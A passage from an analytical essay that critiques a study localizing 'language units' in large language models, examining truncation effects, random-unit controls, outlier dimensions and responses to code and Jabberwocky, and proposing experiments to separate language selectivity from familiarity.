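AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot do any task put to it in words, which they attribute to language models taking only language as input. But they also gave the models arithmetic equations and C++ code as examples of input that is not language, and this material could also be used to test specificity. A researcher could ablate the language units and measure how much surprisal rises on English and on C++. If it rose steeply for English and hardly at all for C++, general damage would be an unlikely explanation. A steep rise for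 both would be inconclusive, since code contains English words in its comments and variable names.

The GLUE results show some selectivity, but it is hard to interpret. Scores for acceptability and sentiment fell much more than scores on two of the inference tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that those two tasks may rely partly on other units. But some scores had little room to fall. Falcon-7B dropped from 80.1 to 25.8 on SyntaxGym but only from 48.4 to 45.1 on GLUE, where the intact model already scored poorly.

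### What remains after 12 tokens

Cutting the stimuli to 12 tokens removes some of the problems described earlier. If both stimuli reach the limit, their final tokens are at the same position. The localizer uses only the final token, so its measurement excludes any massive activation at the first token. The examples printed in the paper have no full stops, so a difference in closing punctuation is unlikely.

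But the cut makes the final tokens less alike. One of the printed sentences is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy". If every word is one token, the sentence just fits and ends on "diplomacy". If "intrigue" takes two tokens, or if a start marker counts towards the limit, it ends on "or". Either way, the last token is a whole word.

One of the printed lists starts "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs elibonce". Suppose "ot" and "vo" take one token each, "momp", "frot" and "mogs" take two each, and "detlerence" takes three. The first six items then use 11 tokens, and the cut falls after the first fragment of "elibonce". The model never receives the other five items. They were meaningless, so losing them hardly matters for content, but the localizer now compares the ends of words with a point inside a non-word.

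The exact splits depend on the tokenizer, and some lists will happen to end on a complete non-word. A researcher could therefore sort the 240 lists by whether the last token completes a non-word and check whether the selected units respond differently to the two groups. If they do, some of the measured selectivity comes from the cut.

### Raw outputs

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared block outputs before the next normalisation layer. If non-words shorten the activation vector at the final token, units whose normalised activation stays the same will move up the list of language-selective units. If non-words lengthen the vector, real language units may drop off the list.

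The paper doesn't report norms for the two conditions, so the size and direction of any shift are unknown. Measuring them would take one more pass over the 480 stimuli, and re-ranking the units by normalised activation would show how many of the top units depend on scale.

### The random units

The random sets did little damage in nine of the ten models, but they were a weak comparison. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't match them to the selected units for magnitude, variance or layer, and drew them only from units the localizer had not selected. If a model has a few units it can't do without, and the localizer has selected them for whatever reason, no random set can contain them. The random sets would then do little damage even if the selected units had no specific role in language.

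Gemma-2B is the exception. Ablating a random 0.5% of its units lowered its score by 0.8 points, but ablating a random 1% lowered it by 9.5. It was also the only one of five models whose continuation of "The quick brown fox" changed after a random ablation, becoming "jumped over the lazy lamb".

The score of 60.3 is an average over three random sets, so one of them could have done about as much damage as ablating the language units. If the other two did no harm, that set must have scored about 41, which is close to the scores after ablating the language units. By the same arithmetic, it would have scored 37.4 on SyntaxGym and 54.3 on BLiMP, compared with 38.2 and 56.3 after ablating the top 46 language units.

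Suppose Gemma-2B has 15 such units outside the selected list, for instance one dimension in each of 15 of its 18 blocks. The chance that at least one of three random sets includes any of them is about 36% when each set covers 1% of units, and 20% when it covers 0.5%. A result like Gemma-2B's would then be unsurprising, but the result doesn't prove that such units exist. All three sets may instead have done moderate damage, with the harm growing quickly once enough units were removed. The three separate scores would distinguish these possibilities.

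### The outlier objection

One possible objection is that the localizer mainly found outlier dimensions, whose removal would harm almost any task. Zeroing units can also push activations outside their usual range, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, so a fall in performance doesn't by itself show that a unit was important for the task.

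The objection is also worth taking seriously because the localizer selects a unit by its activation at the final token, while an ablation normally removes the unit at every token. In some models, a dimension with a massive activation at the first token also has unusually large activations at other tokens. The localizer could select such a dimension because its final-token activation differs slightly but consistently between sentences and non-words. Ablating it would then also remove the massive activation at the first token, which attention sinks may depend on.

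The scores fit the objection better in some models than in others. In Gemma-2B, the first 46 units account for about three quarters of the total loss at 1%, as expected if a few units did most of the damage. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first 163 units account for only 8% of that model's loss. LLaMA-2-13B's average score drops suddenly, from 59.8 without the top 512 units to 34.8 without the top 1,024. If one unit between those ranks is responsible, repeatedly halving the range would find it in nine runs. A smooth decline would rule out a single outlier as the cause.

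Hanna and colleagues' experiments offer indirect evidence about a language network. They looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that are enough for a model to perform a task, in five models and ten tasks. Their control inputs were ordinary text. For example, the control for "The keys on the cabinet" was "The key on the cabinet". Circuits for different formal tasks, such as grammar tasks, overlapped little, so Hanna and colleagues say a single formal network "remains elusive". However, these circuits performed other formal tasks better than tasks such as reasoning, which suggests some shared mechanism. The experiments don't test whether the units in AlKhamissi and colleagues' lists are falsely selective, because a circuit consists of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, not individual units.

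No published reanalysis seems to have re-ranked these units after normalisation, replaced the non-words with a more ordinary control or ablated the outliers separately. Wu and colleagues' audit comes closest, but its language test compares Chinese with English. The artefact is therefore possible in this study, but nobody has demonstrated it.

### Responses to other kinds of input

The best evidence against the artefact comes from inputs that the localizer didn't use. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the selected units' responses to four new sets of stimuli: sentences, shuffled words, Jabberwocky sentences and shuffled Jabberwocky. In the brain's language areas, sentences draw the strongest response, shuffled Jabberwocky the weakest, and the other two fall in between. The models' language units showed a similar pattern, but random units did not. The language units also responded less to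 arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences with the same number of tokens.

The table compares what three simple explanations predict. A unit might respond to language, to any familiar kind of text, or to a whole word at the final token.

| Input | Responds to language | Responds to familiar text | Responds to a whole final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | High | High | High |
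| Shuffled words | Middle | Middle | High |
| Jabberwocky | Middle | Middle | Depends on the last word |
| Shuffled Jabberwocky | Low | Low | Depends on the last word |
| C++ code | Low | High, if training included much code | Mostly low |
| Random characters | Low | Low | Low |

The first four rows barely separate the first two explanations, because the inputs with less language are also less ordinary. The resemblance to the brain is therefore expected whether the units respond to language or to how ordinary a text is. The comparison with random units doesn't help much, because the localizer chose the language units for responding strongly to sentences and weakly to non-words.

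Code is more informative because many of these models saw a lot of it in training. A unit that responds to anything familiar should therefore respond strongly to C++. The weaker response is evidence against a pure naturalness account, at least for the average unit in those models. Arithmetic is weaker evidence because numbers are hard to predict even in familiar equations. For example, one of 100 equally likely numbers has a surprisal of about 4.6 nats.

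AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report surprisal for any of these inputs. If C++ had lower surprisal than shuffled words but also drew a weaker response, surprisal alone couldn't explain the pattern. A fragment of C++ also often ends in a bracket or a semicolon, so a unit that responds to whole words at the final token would respond weakly to code too. The shuffled Jabberwocky could help test this, because a researcher could compare strings that end on a real word, as the printed example does with "SHE", with strings that end on a non-word.

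The third gap is that the published profile averages over the selected units and over ten models. If half the units responded to code as strongly as to sentences and the other half did not respond to code at all, the mean response to code would be half the mean response to sentences. And if the mean uses raw activations, one outlier with a magnitude of 1,000 among 1,309 units with a magnitude of 1 would account for 43% of the mean. Counting the units that respond more to sentences than to code would avoid both problems.

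Another study by some of the same researchers only partly reproduced the brain-like pattern. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained two small models similar to GPT-2, one with an extra objective that made neighbouring units respond alike. They localized language units with 160 sentences and 160 lists of non-words. In the model with the extra objective, these units responded more to sentences than to Jabberwocky or non-words, but no more to sentences than to shuffled words. The ordinary model also failed to match the brain data, and Rathi and colleagues suspect a general shortcoming of transformers.

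Equal responses to sentences and shuffled words would be odd for units that combine words into sentence meanings. They would also be odd for units that track surprisal, since shuffling makes words harder to predict. The result would fit units that respond to known words or to whole-word tokens. But it may not carry over to the models AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, because most of those were much larger, and because Rathi and colleagues recorded activations inside the blocks instead of at their outputs.

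### Predicting brain responses

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the language units to predict people's brain responses to sentences. With 0.03125% or 0.0625% of each model's units, the language units predicted responses significantly better than random units did in both datasets. With 0.125% or 0.25%, they were significantly better in only one dataset, and with 0.5% or 1%, they were not significantly better in either.

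This is modest evidence against a pure change of scale, since there is no obvious reason why a unit that the localizer selected only for its steadiness would predict differences between sentences. It is weaker evidence against sensitivity to oddness. Surprisal is one of the main things that determine how strongly the brain's language areas respond to a sentence, so units that track surprisal should predict those responses fairly well.

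### Can language be separated from familiar text?

One could object that the distinction between language and familiar text doesn't apply to a language model. Most of the text it learns from is ordinary language, so a unit that detects familiar text may be a language unit.

The two do nearly coincide, but not completely:

| | Familiar from training | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | Ordinary sentences | Sentences in odd casing that the model still understands |
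| **Not language** | Code, in a model trained on code | Lists of non-words |

The localizer compares the top left cell with the bottom right, so both properties change at once. Let $r_S$, $r_O$, $r_K$ and $r_N$ be a unit's mean responses to ordinary sentences, oddly cased sentences, code and non-words. If language and familiarity contribute separately to the response, then

$$r_S - r_N = \underbrace{(r_S - r_K)}_{\text{language}} + \underbrace{(r_K - r_N)}_{\text{familiarity}}$$

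Here code serves as the ordinary set $M$ from the first section. In a hypothetical unit with $r_S = 3.0$, $r_K = 2.1$ and $r_N = 2.0$, language would account for 0.9 of the selectivity and familiarity for 0.1. The oddly cased sentences test whether these contributions are separate. If they are, $r_S - r_K - r_O + r_N$ should be about zero, so $r_O$ should be about 2.9.

The check may fail for some units. A unit that responds at 3.0 to ordinary sentences and 2.0 to everything else responds more strongly only when the input is both language and familiar, so its selectivity can't be divided between the two. The objection would be right about such a unit. Finding out how many there are requires measurement, and AlKhamissi and colleagues' stimuli already cover three of the four cells.

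Code is an imperfect example of familiar text that isn't language, because it has its own grammar and borrows English words. Comparing sentences with code can support the claim that a unit prefers natural language to programming languages, but not a broader claim about language.

### Experiments that would separate them

The easiest experiment reuses the existing 240 sentences. A researcher could run them in lower case and in capitals, as a contrast that varies only naturalness, and count how many of the units this contrast selects are also on the original list.

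A second experiment needs a model that has learned both English and code, as several of the ten have. The researcher would run one localizer with sentences and non-words, and another with working code and scrambled code. If familiarity drives both results, the two localizers should select many of the same units, and ablating either set should harm English and code alike. If the first set is specific to language, ablating the units found only by the first localizer should harm English more than code, and ablating those found only by the second should have the opposite effect.

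Models trained on only one kind of text would also help, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) shows that this approach is practical by using separate language-trained and code-trained models. English sentences and non-words are both fairly unfamiliar to a model trained mainly on code, but they still split into tokens differently. High t values in that model would therefore suggest that tokens account for part of the contrast. A network with random weights gives a similar baseline, since nothing is familiar to it, and AlKhamissi and colleagues' code already has an option to run the localizer on an untrained model.

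The most direct experiment would make non-words familiar. A researcher could continue training a small model on ordinary text mixed with thousands of non-word lists, and train a copy for just as long on ordinary text alone. Running the localizer on both models, with new lists, would show how much of the contrast disappears once non-words are familiar. Some difference in surprisal would remain, because even a model trained on such lists can't predict which made-up word comes next. If the t values were nearly the same in both models, unfamiliarity could explain little of the original result.
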